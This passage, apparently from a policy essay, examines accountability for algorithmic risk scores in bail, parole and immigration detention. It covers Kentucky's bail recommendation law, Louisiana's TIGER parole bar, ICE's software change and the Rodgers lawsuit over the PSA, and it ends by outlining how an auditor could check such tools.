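The tool's influence on sentences weakened over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other information shows it is wrong. They conclude that existing studies don't show judges relying too much on scores. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

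A small average effect is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens when the score is wrong, and most of these studies didn't identify which scores were wrong. Judges who gradually come to ignore a tool will be misled by it less often, but they will also ignore its correct scores.

### Why the studies disagree

The Dane County judge set less needless cash bail than the PSA would have, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. Much of the difference between these results may come from the PSA's cut-off for recommending cash bail. With the PSA hidden, the Dane County judge set cash bail in 25% of cases, while the tool recommended it in 36%. A stricter cut-off usually leads to more needless cash bail, regardless of how well the scores rank people. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the judges and the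 algorithm at the same release rate. With a more lenient cut-off, the PSA might have compared better with the Dane County judge.

In Utah, the PSA was far more lenient than the judges, though the same points table was harsher than the judges in Dane County. Imai and colleagues describe a randomized trial of 9,855 cases in Utah. In cases where the judges didn't see the PSA, it recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of people, but the judges granted it to fewer than one in five. Seeing the PSA reduced disagreement between the judges and the PSA from about 58% of cases to 52%, about the same shift as in Dane County.

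The Utah judges also decided from paperwork, with no hearing, so no defense lawyer was there to point out a wrong entry. In Dane County, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides all received the PSA, so three people had a chance to catch a mistake.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which a machine learning model, much more complex than the PSA, could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges made their worst mistakes with high-risk people facing minor charges, whom they tended to release. The simulations assumed that courts would follow the model, so the benefits may be much smaller when judges are free to reject its predictions.

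Finally, the studies count different things as mistakes. Angelova and colleagues studied a court where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that raises that risk is an error by the court's own standard. Virginia's judges could also consider punishment and deterrence. Imai and colleagues object to judging decisions by risk alone, because a high-risk person may be one whom cash bail would not deter. They would distinguish people whose arrest cash bail would prevent, people it would not affect, and people it would make more likely to reoffend. A judge who releases a high-risk man because cash bail would not deter him may be right, even if the man is arrested again.

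### An override without a reason

Suppose the PSA recommends cash bail for the 22-year-old shoplifting defendant, but a Dane County commissioner releases him on a signature bond. She may have noticed that his missed hearing was a clerk's mistake, or heard that he has just found a job. She may think cash bail is too much for shoplifting at any level of risk, or she may have based the decision only on his appearance. Without a recorded reason, the data show only the recommendation and her decision, which are the same in all four cases.

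An agency that reports a 25% override rate has shown that its judges don't follow the tool blindly, but not that they catch its mistakes. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, since a judge may agree with a recommendation after careful thought or without reading anything else. Angelova and colleagues could tell good judges from bad ones only by looking at many cases per judge. Their method can show that a judge's overrides are worse than chance on average, but not whether the override in a particular defendant's case was sound.

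Recorded reasons would separate disputed facts from disagreements about policy, and someone else could then check the facts, although a judge may give a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. If the commissioner released the man because his missed hearing was a clerk's mistake but told nobody, the wrong entry will count against him again at his next arrest. Much the same happened in Allegheny County, where workers compensated for wrong scores one call at a time while the software kept producing them.

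## Do recommendations let decision makers pass on the blame?

If a judge releases someone against a tool's advice and that person then hurts somebody, reporters can point out that the judge ignored a warning. A judge who followed a recommendation to release can at least reply that the tool advised it. If judges care about avoiding blame, a recommendation could change their decisions even if it gives them no new information about the defendant.

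### When does delegation become laundering?

A careful definition of this kind of blame-shifting comes from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They take responsibility for an action to mean that other people can fairly ask you to explain your reasons for it. A person launders her agency, on their account, when all of these are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
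2. She makes sure that another person, process or machine helps cause what happens.
3. She suggests, openly or not, that this other cause is neutral, reliable or relevant.
4. This hides how much she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

Their example is the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do this but would rather not face the colleagues who teach the subject. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, and when the colleagues complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision. They can no longer get her to explain her real reasons.

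A second chair also wants to abolish the subject and knows how any committee would vote, but she appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. Rubel and colleagues regard this as legitimate delegation. She owes her colleagues an explanation only for letting a committee decide, and she can give it honestly. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because the two chairs differ mainly in their motives, which their colleagues can't see. Rubel and colleagues also leave open whether someone can launder her agency without meaning to.

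They find a clear case in Houston's public schools. The district rated teachers with a company's secret software that used pupils' test results, and in three years it pushed out 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on test scores, so the teachers who lost their jobs probably got the wrong explanation. The district also refused to correct individual errors, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' ratings.

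Rubel and colleagues think the *Loomis* ruling prevents laundering because a judge who uses COMPAS must also give independent reasons for the sentence. A judge who wrote only that he agreed with the COMPAS report would be laundering his agency, even if he had thought hard about the case. But a judge can base the sentence on the score and then find independent reasons for it in a long criminal record. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that such a judge would be hiding the score's influence, not his own. That may keep him outside their definition of laundering, but he would still be giving the defendant a false account of the decision.

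### When a person takes the blame for a machine

A judge who does this also takes responsibility for a decision that a formula largely made. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people who end up in that position without choosing it. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

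One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had left them without the information they needed, and the managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks.

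Bail judges can be in a similar position. A judge who hears only that a defendant is "moderate risk" can't tell whether somebody overlooked a conviction when calculating the score. If the judge releases the defendant and he commits a serious crime, newspapers will still name the judge.

Judges are also blamed more for leniency than for harshness. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only when the judge is lenient. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh and to welcome anything that lets them share the blame for leniency.

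### A natural experiment in Kentucky

Albright tested whether a recommendation has an effect of its own. From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points, including 7 for a pending case. A court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the charges and the incident, and could mention whether the defendant's risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

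On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending that judges not require money bail from people rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people rated high risk and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The law recommended leniency for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been setting bail without requiring money in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

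Albright compares two theories of how such a recommendation works. If it only improves judges' predictions, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk levels. The other theory is that it makes a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if lenient × blame for it > chance of detention if harsh × cost to the judge of detention

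Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge loses 10 units of reputation when blamed for misconduct and 2 for detaining someone, and that half of the people given money bail stay in jail. The judge's expected loss from setting money bail is then 1 unit, so the judge sets it for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation halves the loss from blame to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct now avoids money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. On this theory, leniency should increase for low- and moderate-risk people and stay the same for high-risk people.

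### What happened to bail

Albright first compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants. The data covered about 131,000 cases, excluding offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points (16 to 17 in the paper's regression table) from a base of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, while high-risk defendants saw no similar rise.

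The second comparison looks at defendants close to the cut-off. Those with 13 points are much like those with 14, but only those with 13 get the recommendation. After the law took effect, judges were lenient 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of this gap has other causes, because defendants just below the cut-off also had the milder label "moderate" and fewer felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the effect of the recommendation, about 40% of the 16% leniency rate among defendants with 14 points.

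But the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

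The remaining 20% of cases can explain at most 1.6 points of the effect. If the label caused the entire old 6.5-point gap at the high-risk cut-off, and influenced judges in 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

This range is less exact than it looks because it leaves out the uncertainty in the gaps from before the law, which Albright estimated from less than three months of data.

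A simpler check is more convincing. Albright picked out people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had a score of zero, which means no convictions, pending cases or missed hearings. A judge doesn't need a formula to see that they are low-risk. Leniency still rose by about 15 points in these cases.

| Cases | Base rate of leniency | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | About 15 points | About 50% |
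| Close to the high-risk cut-off, adjusted | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanors with a score of zero | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

Similar evidence comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations. But its risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

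### Did judges want protection?

These results make it hard to believe that recommendations work only by improving predictions, but they don't prove that judges were protecting themselves. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about their reputations and considers just two theories, so evidence against one automatically favors the other.

Real judges could have had other reasons to change. Some may have followed the recommendation because it was part of a statute and they think following statutes is their job. Others may have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it. A judge might also have taken it as information about what "moderate" means, since the label comes without a percentage. This last reason can't explain changes in decisions about people with a score of zero, but the first two can. The court data can't rule out those two because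 they record judges' decisions but not their reasons.

Albright's evidence about motives is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) provides better evidence, from interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts. Several said they feared seeing their decisions in the local newspaper. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted sometimes using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If the victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall explains that the statute and the score guide the decision.

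Hall is passing on the blame if he had already decided to release the defendant and mentioned the score to end the argument, because he has then withheld his real reasons from the victim. If the score persuaded him, he has given the victim an honest explanation. The word "justification" suggests that he sometimes cites the score for a decision he has already made.

Esthappan also watched judges open hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from a score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case. One judge interrupted a public defender who was citing a client's low score and ordered the client detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. These judges could invoke the score when it supported their decision and set it aside otherwise. The interviews show that some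 judges use scores to shield themselves from blame, but not how much of Kentucky's increase came from this.

Elections provide another test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not what the tool predicts. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

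According to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the sample contained 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released the defendant in about two-thirds of those. They normally felt free to reject this advice, so the change before elections is more telling.

This is good evidence that judges respond to public scrutiny, but weaker evidence that they wanted to use the tool as protection from blame. A judge who simply became harsher before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain. The sample of seventeen judges is also small. And judges can follow the tool more closely without using it well, even though most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it.

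The blame theory doesn't easily explain what happened in Kentucky. Release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). The law was still in force, so judges could still have pointed to it. They may have learned that it gave them little protection, or they may have followed it at first because court administrators pressed them to. Esthappan links the decline to fading support from the bureaucracy. Kentucky also switched to the PSA in 2013, so the later years don't provide a clear test of either explanation.

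An experiment could test whether judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame. A court could give every judge the recommendation but randomly choose whether it also appears in the public record. A recommendation that nobody else can see can't shield a judge from blame. If judges followed it only when it was public, they would probably be using it for protection. If they followed it equally often in private, they would more likely be obeying the law or persuaded by the recommendation.

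### Cover for leniency, or nobody to answer for it?

If judges do want protection from blame, a legislature that thinks its jails hold too many harmless people might be right to provide it. The public benefits from releasing them, but the judge alone takes the blame when a release goes wrong. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) argues that Kentucky and Virginia choose judges through a political process that gives them an incentive to look tough on crime, and that this has undermined reform. By publishing a recommendation, the legislature openly takes on some of the judge's blame, and it can then defend its policy or repeal it.

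The leniency may also do little harm. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who often follow recommendations release more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom do, with no difference in reoffending. The judges chose how often to follow the tool, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the result gives a legislature some reason to encourage judges to follow the recommendations.

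The objection is that nobody may end up taking the blame. Kentucky's legislature decided that moderate-risk people should not have to pay, but the state's pretrial agency had created the tool that defined "moderate". In March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, a revision raised the threshold for high risk from 13 points to 14 and the points for a pending case from 5 to 7. If a victim asks why a man with 13 points was released, the judge can cite the legislature, the legislature can cite the risk level, and the agency can cite its statistics. All three answers would be true, but nobody would have defended releasing people with 13 points.

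A recommendation to detain also makes leniency riskier for a judge, as the Milwaukee case suggests. If a Dane County commissioner rejected the recommendation of cash bail for the 22-year-old shoplifting defendant, the commissioner would take more of the blame for anything the defendant did next. Judges already risked little blame for harsh decisions, so a recommendation to detain would add little protection. A legislature that wants to encourage leniency could avoid this problem as Kentucky did, by recommending release for some people and making no recommendation for the rest.

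What happens after a bad outcome shows whether a recommendation legitimately protects a judge from blame or hides who is responsible. If a released man commits a serious crime, legislators should be able to explain why they recommended release at his risk level, and the agency should be able to explain why it assigned him that level. The judge should still have to explain why nothing in the man's case called for an exception. The same should hold when a judge follows a recommendation to detain a man and he loses his job because he is in jail, though that case is much less likely to make the news.

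## Who answers for what a score triggers?

Kentucky's legislature advised judges not to require money bail from people rated moderate risk. In Louisiana, a prisoner rated moderate risk cannot ask for parole. The two states use different tools, but a single tool could be used in both ways, because a formula doesn't determine what happens to people with a given score. Louisiana has attached three different consequences to one set of scores in about ten years.

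### A tool for assigning services

The state's tool is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, reported in April 2025 that it grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. According to Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, the prisoners most likely to reoffend were supposed to get the most counseling, therapy and job training.

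In 2018 officials also began using the scores in parole decisions. Some members of the parole board refused parole to anyone rated above low risk. Others, such as the former judge Tony Marabella, cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and the programs he had completed. In March 2024 the governor signed a bill by Senator Patrick McMath that made a low-risk rating a condition of parole from that August (Louisiana State Legislature, *SB5*, 2024). Seven national experts told ProPublica and Verite News that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole.

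TIGER's inputs suit its first purpose, choosing which prisoners to treat, better than its latest one, informing parole decisions. Most of them concern the past, such as work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, and none gives credit for classes, treatment or training in prison. Leaving treatment out makes sense when a prison needs to know each person's risk before treatment, but a parole board needs to know the risk afterward. PATTERN, the federal tool, does subtract points for completed programs.

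A new purpose also calls for a new cut-off. Let W be the harm of flagging someone who would not have reoffended, and M the harm of failing to flag someone who will. Flagging a person whose chance of reoffending is p does more good than harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

Suppose M is 9 (all values of M and W here are invented). A needless counseling course does little harm, so W might be 1, and the prison should flag everyone with more than a 10% chance of reoffending. Needless years in prison are much worse, so W might be 6, which raises the cut-off to 40%. A man with a 20% chance of reoffending should therefore get both the counseling and the parole hearing.

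The 2024 law contains no such number. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, a prisoner needs a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument approved by the corrections secretary. The statute doesn't name TIGER, so the secretary could apparently change who qualifies by approving a different instrument, without another vote. The wording is also older than TIGER. Justia's *2011 Louisiana Laws* (2011) lists the same clause as a condition in one part of the parole law, and the legislature applied it much more widely in 2024.

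### Two men with the same score

Calvin Alexander, 70, is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses and expected a parole hearing in September 2024. In prison he had trained for a trade, taken anger management classes and joined a drug treatment program, and he was keeping a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that his TIGER rating was moderate and he was no longer eligible for parole. An old parole violation counted heavily against him. He had been drinking and had stayed out after curfew while on parole for a 1994 drug possession conviction.

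Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal history when the board heard his case in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offenses and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. His warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether the instrument might be wrong and whether Allen could prove it wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

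Allen's success doesn't show that his score was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. The board might also have turned Alexander down, because its membership had changed by 2024. But Roche' could ask Allen about his score, and the board can no longer ask about the score of anyone rated moderate or high.

Alexander, who can't read or write, dictated a letter to a fellow prisoner saying that prisoners have no idea how officials arrive at the scores. A points table would have explained his rating but given him little to contest. As long as the parole violation was recorded correctly, the total was right, and nothing he did in prison could change it.

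### How much of the fall in parole comes from the score?

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were ineligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the parole board canceled at least 70 hearings because of a prisoner's score. A second analysis by ProPublica and Verite News, from January 2026, compares Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the previous two.

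| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| **Paroled per 100 hearings** | **48** | **26** |

At the old release rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. So about 515 of the 673 lost releases came from the board holding fewer hearings, and about 158 from it denying release more often. The score bar can explain only part of the 515. If anything, it should have raised the release rate, since the prisoners who still got hearings were more often low-risk.

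Several other changes reduced the number of hearings. Prisoners now need three years without a major disciplinary offense instead of one, and someone the board rejects must wait five years to reapply instead of two. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, also points to a 2017 law that let more nonviolent prisoners apply. The law produced a surge of hearings that faded once those people had been released, leaving a larger share of violent and sexual offenses among the remaining cases.

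The board also became stricter. Every release now requires a unanimous vote, whereas a majority used to be enough in some cases. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees vote for parole in only about 21% of cases. In August 2025, four of five members voted to free a man whose mother and local assistant police chief supported him. The fifth voted no, so the man must wait five years to try again.

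A separate law ended parole for nearly everyone who commits an offense on or after August 1, 2024 (Louisiana State Legislature, *Parole ineligibility*, 2024). That law will matter a great deal later, but it can explain little of the fall so far, because few of those people would have reached a parole date yet.

### The legislature's defense

McMath told a Senate committee that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release, and that he wanted the system to run more efficiently. This is hard to believe, since the board's own reports show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, though a board can hear fewer cases and still have a long queue. Even then, a score could shorten the wait for deserving prisoners by putting low-risk cases first, without permanently turning everyone else away.

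Landry argued on safety grounds that people who get out early "come back into the system again and again". In the corrections department's 2023 figures, 22.2% of parolees returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full sentences. Parole may not have caused that difference, because the board chose the people it thought safest. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the old board was choosing badly.

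The law may also be open to a constitutional challenge. The US Constitution forbids states to increase a punishment after the crime, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that tying parole to a score a prisoner can't improve appears to do that. No court seems to have ruled on this in a TIGER case, and the requirement was still in force when WRKF (2026) republished the second analysis in late January. A prisoner would probably have to bring the challenge in the 19th Judicial District Court, because the state's highest court sent a dispute over a man's parole eligibility there after vacating a trial court's ruling in FindLaw's *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden*.

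### ICE removes an option from its software

Louisiana's legislators voted in public, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, made a comparable change in a software update. Its Risk Classification Assessment rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then produces a recommendation, which officers and their supervisors can accept or override. The tool originally had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

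The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and stopped recommending release on June 5, 2017, under President Trump. It still rated some people low-risk on both scales, but the best recommendation they could now get was a referral to a supervisor.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), David Hausman, who had earlier litigated against ICE at the American Civil Liberties Union, measured the effect of the second change by comparing decisions made just before and just after June 5, 2017. If nothing else changed on that date, the update must have caused any sudden change in the decisions. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

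Besides removing one option, the update changed how the tool scored flight risk and made it refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Suppose the old version rated a woman a low flight risk and recommended release, while the new one rates her medium and recommends detention. An officer who detains her may be responding to the rating or to the recommendation. Hausman acknowledges that the data can't separate the two, so the halving is the effect of the whole update.

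Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterward they rejected detention only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended it in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also overruled more of the releases that officers ordered. Hausman suggests that officers may defer to the tool because, unlike judges, they answer to a boss.

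The New York figures in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a sworn statement for a lawsuit, make the software look less decisive.

| Year | Everyone: detained without bond | Low risk on both scales: detained without bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 97% |
| 2019, to September | 98% | 96% |

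The biggest jump came in 2015, two years before the release option disappeared. The end of bond recommendations might explain the jump for most people, but not for those at low risk on both scales, because the tool had never recommended bond for them. In 2015 the tool still recommended release for 79 of these 124 people, and ICE released only 29. New York's officers were already detaining people against the tool's advice, so at least part of the stricter policy must have come from outside the software.

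### Getting ICE to answer for it

In 2018, Reuters reported the loss of the release option, and records that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue to obtain then revealed the earlier loss of the bond option, according to The Intercept (2020). The formula itself stayed out of public view until *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) described its method, some eight years after ICE began using the tool. Publishing only the points would not have exposed the change to the recommendations, since the same low rating could lead to release before the change and detention after it. The evidence of the change came from a list of ratings, recommendations and final decisions.

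In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defense office, filed the class action *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that ICE's New York office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, although federal law requires a decision about each individual. ICE replied that it had no such policy, and that a supervisor made the final decision in every case after using the tool. It added that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges.

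Judge Alvin Hellerstein did not accept this. In his May 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, he noted that ICE had not claimed the people it arrested suddenly became more dangerous around 2017, and wrote that the agency could not "credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He had already ordered the New York office to be no stricter than it was before June 6, 2017. That was a weak standard if it referred to the months just before the update, because the office had detained 94% of people without bond in 2016.

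The order changed little. An ICE official testified that the agency had not changed any substantive policy to comply and was still using the June 2017 version of the tool, according to a motion by the NYCLU (2020). In a March 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider releasing each person the settlement covered. On August 7, 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating it. Since the settlement took effect, the office had released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reported, even lower rates than before the lawsuit. Hellerstein ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and added a day of court monitoring for every day it fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The tool remains in use, and a government filing from that November, *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), lists its ratings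 beside detainees' names.

### A murder victim's mother sues over the PSA

These cases concern people the state kept locked up, but June Rodgers sued over a release. On April 5, 2017, New Jersey police arrested a man, who had a felony record, for possessing a gun. A court released him the next day without money bail, which Rodgers attributed to his low PSA score. Three days later he allegedly murdered her son Christian, who was 26.

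Rodgers sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, under New Jersey's product liability law. That law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. She argued that the PSA was defective because it leaves out gun possession and sex crimes. She could identify these omissions because the PSA's nine inputs are public.

The trial judge, Rodriguez, dismissed *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* in June 2019. He held that the PSA was not a product and described it as information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech. He added that the PSA could hardly count as the legal cause of the murder, because a judge had been free to reject its recommendation. The foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, emphasized the same point in its announcement of the ruling, *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform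 Dismissed* (2019).

A federal appeals court agreed in March 2020 that the PSA is not a product. Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, reasoned that the foundation does not distribute the PSA commercially, a point Rodgers did not dispute on appeal, and that a formula is neither a physical object nor anything like one. The court did not consider whether the PSA had caused the murder, and its opinion doesn't bind later courts. Equivant could not use the first reason to defend COMPAS, because it sells the tool, but it might be able to use the second.

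The result is probably right for this kind of claim. One murder can't show that a low score was a mistake, since a few low-risk people will commit serious crimes even if every score is accurate. Foundations might also stop publishing formulas if each such crime could lead to a lawsuit. The argument about the judge's freedom is weaker. Albright's Kentucky study found that a recommendation can change decisions even when judges already know the risk level, so a tool may do more than inform them. But Rodgers couldn't use an average effect across thousands of cases to show whether this judge would have released this man anyway.

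Neither court examined whether the man's score was correct or whether the foundation had good reasons for leaving out gun possession. Rodgers had also sued two New Jersey officials, but the claims against them ended before the ruling. She couldn't have won damages from the judge either, because American judges are immune from such suits over their rulings.

### Who had the power to change the outcome?

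| | Louisiana | ICE in New York | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the tool? | Corrections department and university researchers | ICE | Laura and John Arnold Foundation |
| Who chose the consequence? | Legislature | ICE | State of New Jersey |
| Who scored the person? | Corrections department | ICE | Pretrial staff |
| Who could depart from the result? | Nobody, for moderate or high ratings | Officers and supervisors | The judge |
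| Who has had to defend it in court? | Apparently nobody | ICE | The foundation, which won |

Alexander could name someone responsible for every step in his case, but nobody had the power to reconsider it. Louisiana's legislators are the easiest to identify. McMath's name is on the bill, and voters can remove him, but he voted on a rule for thousands of people and never had to consider Alexander's file. The corrections department could fix a wrong entry in that file but could not waive the rule, and the parole board could no longer hear the case. Nordyke, who helped design the tool for another purpose, had no say.

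By contrast, an ICE officer could have released each detainee, and the agency used that fact to deny that it had a general policy. Because a single detention looks like one officer's judgment, the plaintiffs could challenge the policy only after collecting more than six years of decisions. A court order has not made the New York office release more people.

New Jersey's judge had the case in front of him and the power to decide it, which is closer to what accountability requires. But his discretion also helped the foundation avoid explaining in court why it chose its inputs. A state could partly fix this by requiring the tool's publisher to answer reasoned objections to the formula in public, without making it pay damages for every crime.

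Legislatures could also write the cut-off into the law as a probability. Louisiana's statute could deny a hearing to anyone with, say, more than a 30% chance of returning to prison within five years. Legislators would then have to defend that number themselves, and the corrections secretary could not change it by approving a different tool.

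## What must an auditor be able to see and do?

Writing a probability threshold into Louisiana's parole law would achieve little if nobody could check the scores compared against it. In the cases so far, mistakes usually came to light when somebody obtained a particular record. The consultants who reviewed PATTERN needed the developers' code, Glenn Rodriguez needed another prisoner's reassessment, and the lawyers who sued ICE needed years of its decisions. An auditor would need all these kinds of records and the power to act on what they contain.

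Suppose a county scored 10,000 defendants last year with the invented tool that rates remorse. Recorded facts such as missed hearings are worth 0 to 5 points, an AI model's finding of "no remorse" adds 3 more, and a total of 4 or more means high risk. A judge sees the score and a recommendation, then decides. An outside auditor could check the whole process in seven steps.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Failure it catches |
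|---|---|---|
| 1. Recompute the scores | Stored answers, points table, original weights | Wrong sums, misprinted points, faulty software |
| 2. Have second raters redo a sample of inputs | Case files and scoring manual | Overlooked convictions, miscounted hearings, doubtful ratings |
| 3. Run the AI ratings again | The exact text, instructions, settings and model version | Unstable ratings, unannounced changes of model |
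| 4. Change one input at a time | Permission to run the tool on altered cases | Decisions that depend on a single entry, ratings that respond to irrelevant facts |
| 5. Compare scores with outcomes by group | Later arrests and court dates, time in jail, race and sex | Bad weights, scores that mean different things for different groups |
| 6. Review overrides | What the judge saw, the decision and the recorded reason | Automatic agreement, uneven leniency, corrections that nobody passed on |
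| 7. Rescore people and reopen decisions | Authority to order both | Known errors left in place |

### Recomputing the scores

A computer can recompute all 10,000 scores in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to take a sample. But the county must have stored everyone's answers, not only the final categories, as the Bureau of Prisons did. The auditor should start from the designers' original weights, in case the published table contains misprints.

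An Austrian credit case suggests that the auditor should also recompute other people's scores. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. According to the judgment on the legal database BAILII, the Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

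That court appointed an expert to list what CK would need. The list included her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to have the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Inventing a formula that fits a year of other people's scores is much harder than inventing one that fits a single person's score.

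### How many files to recheck

For the second step, new raters read the case files and fill in the form again. They shouldn't know the first answer, the score or what the person did afterward, because any of these could influence them. The number of files depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²

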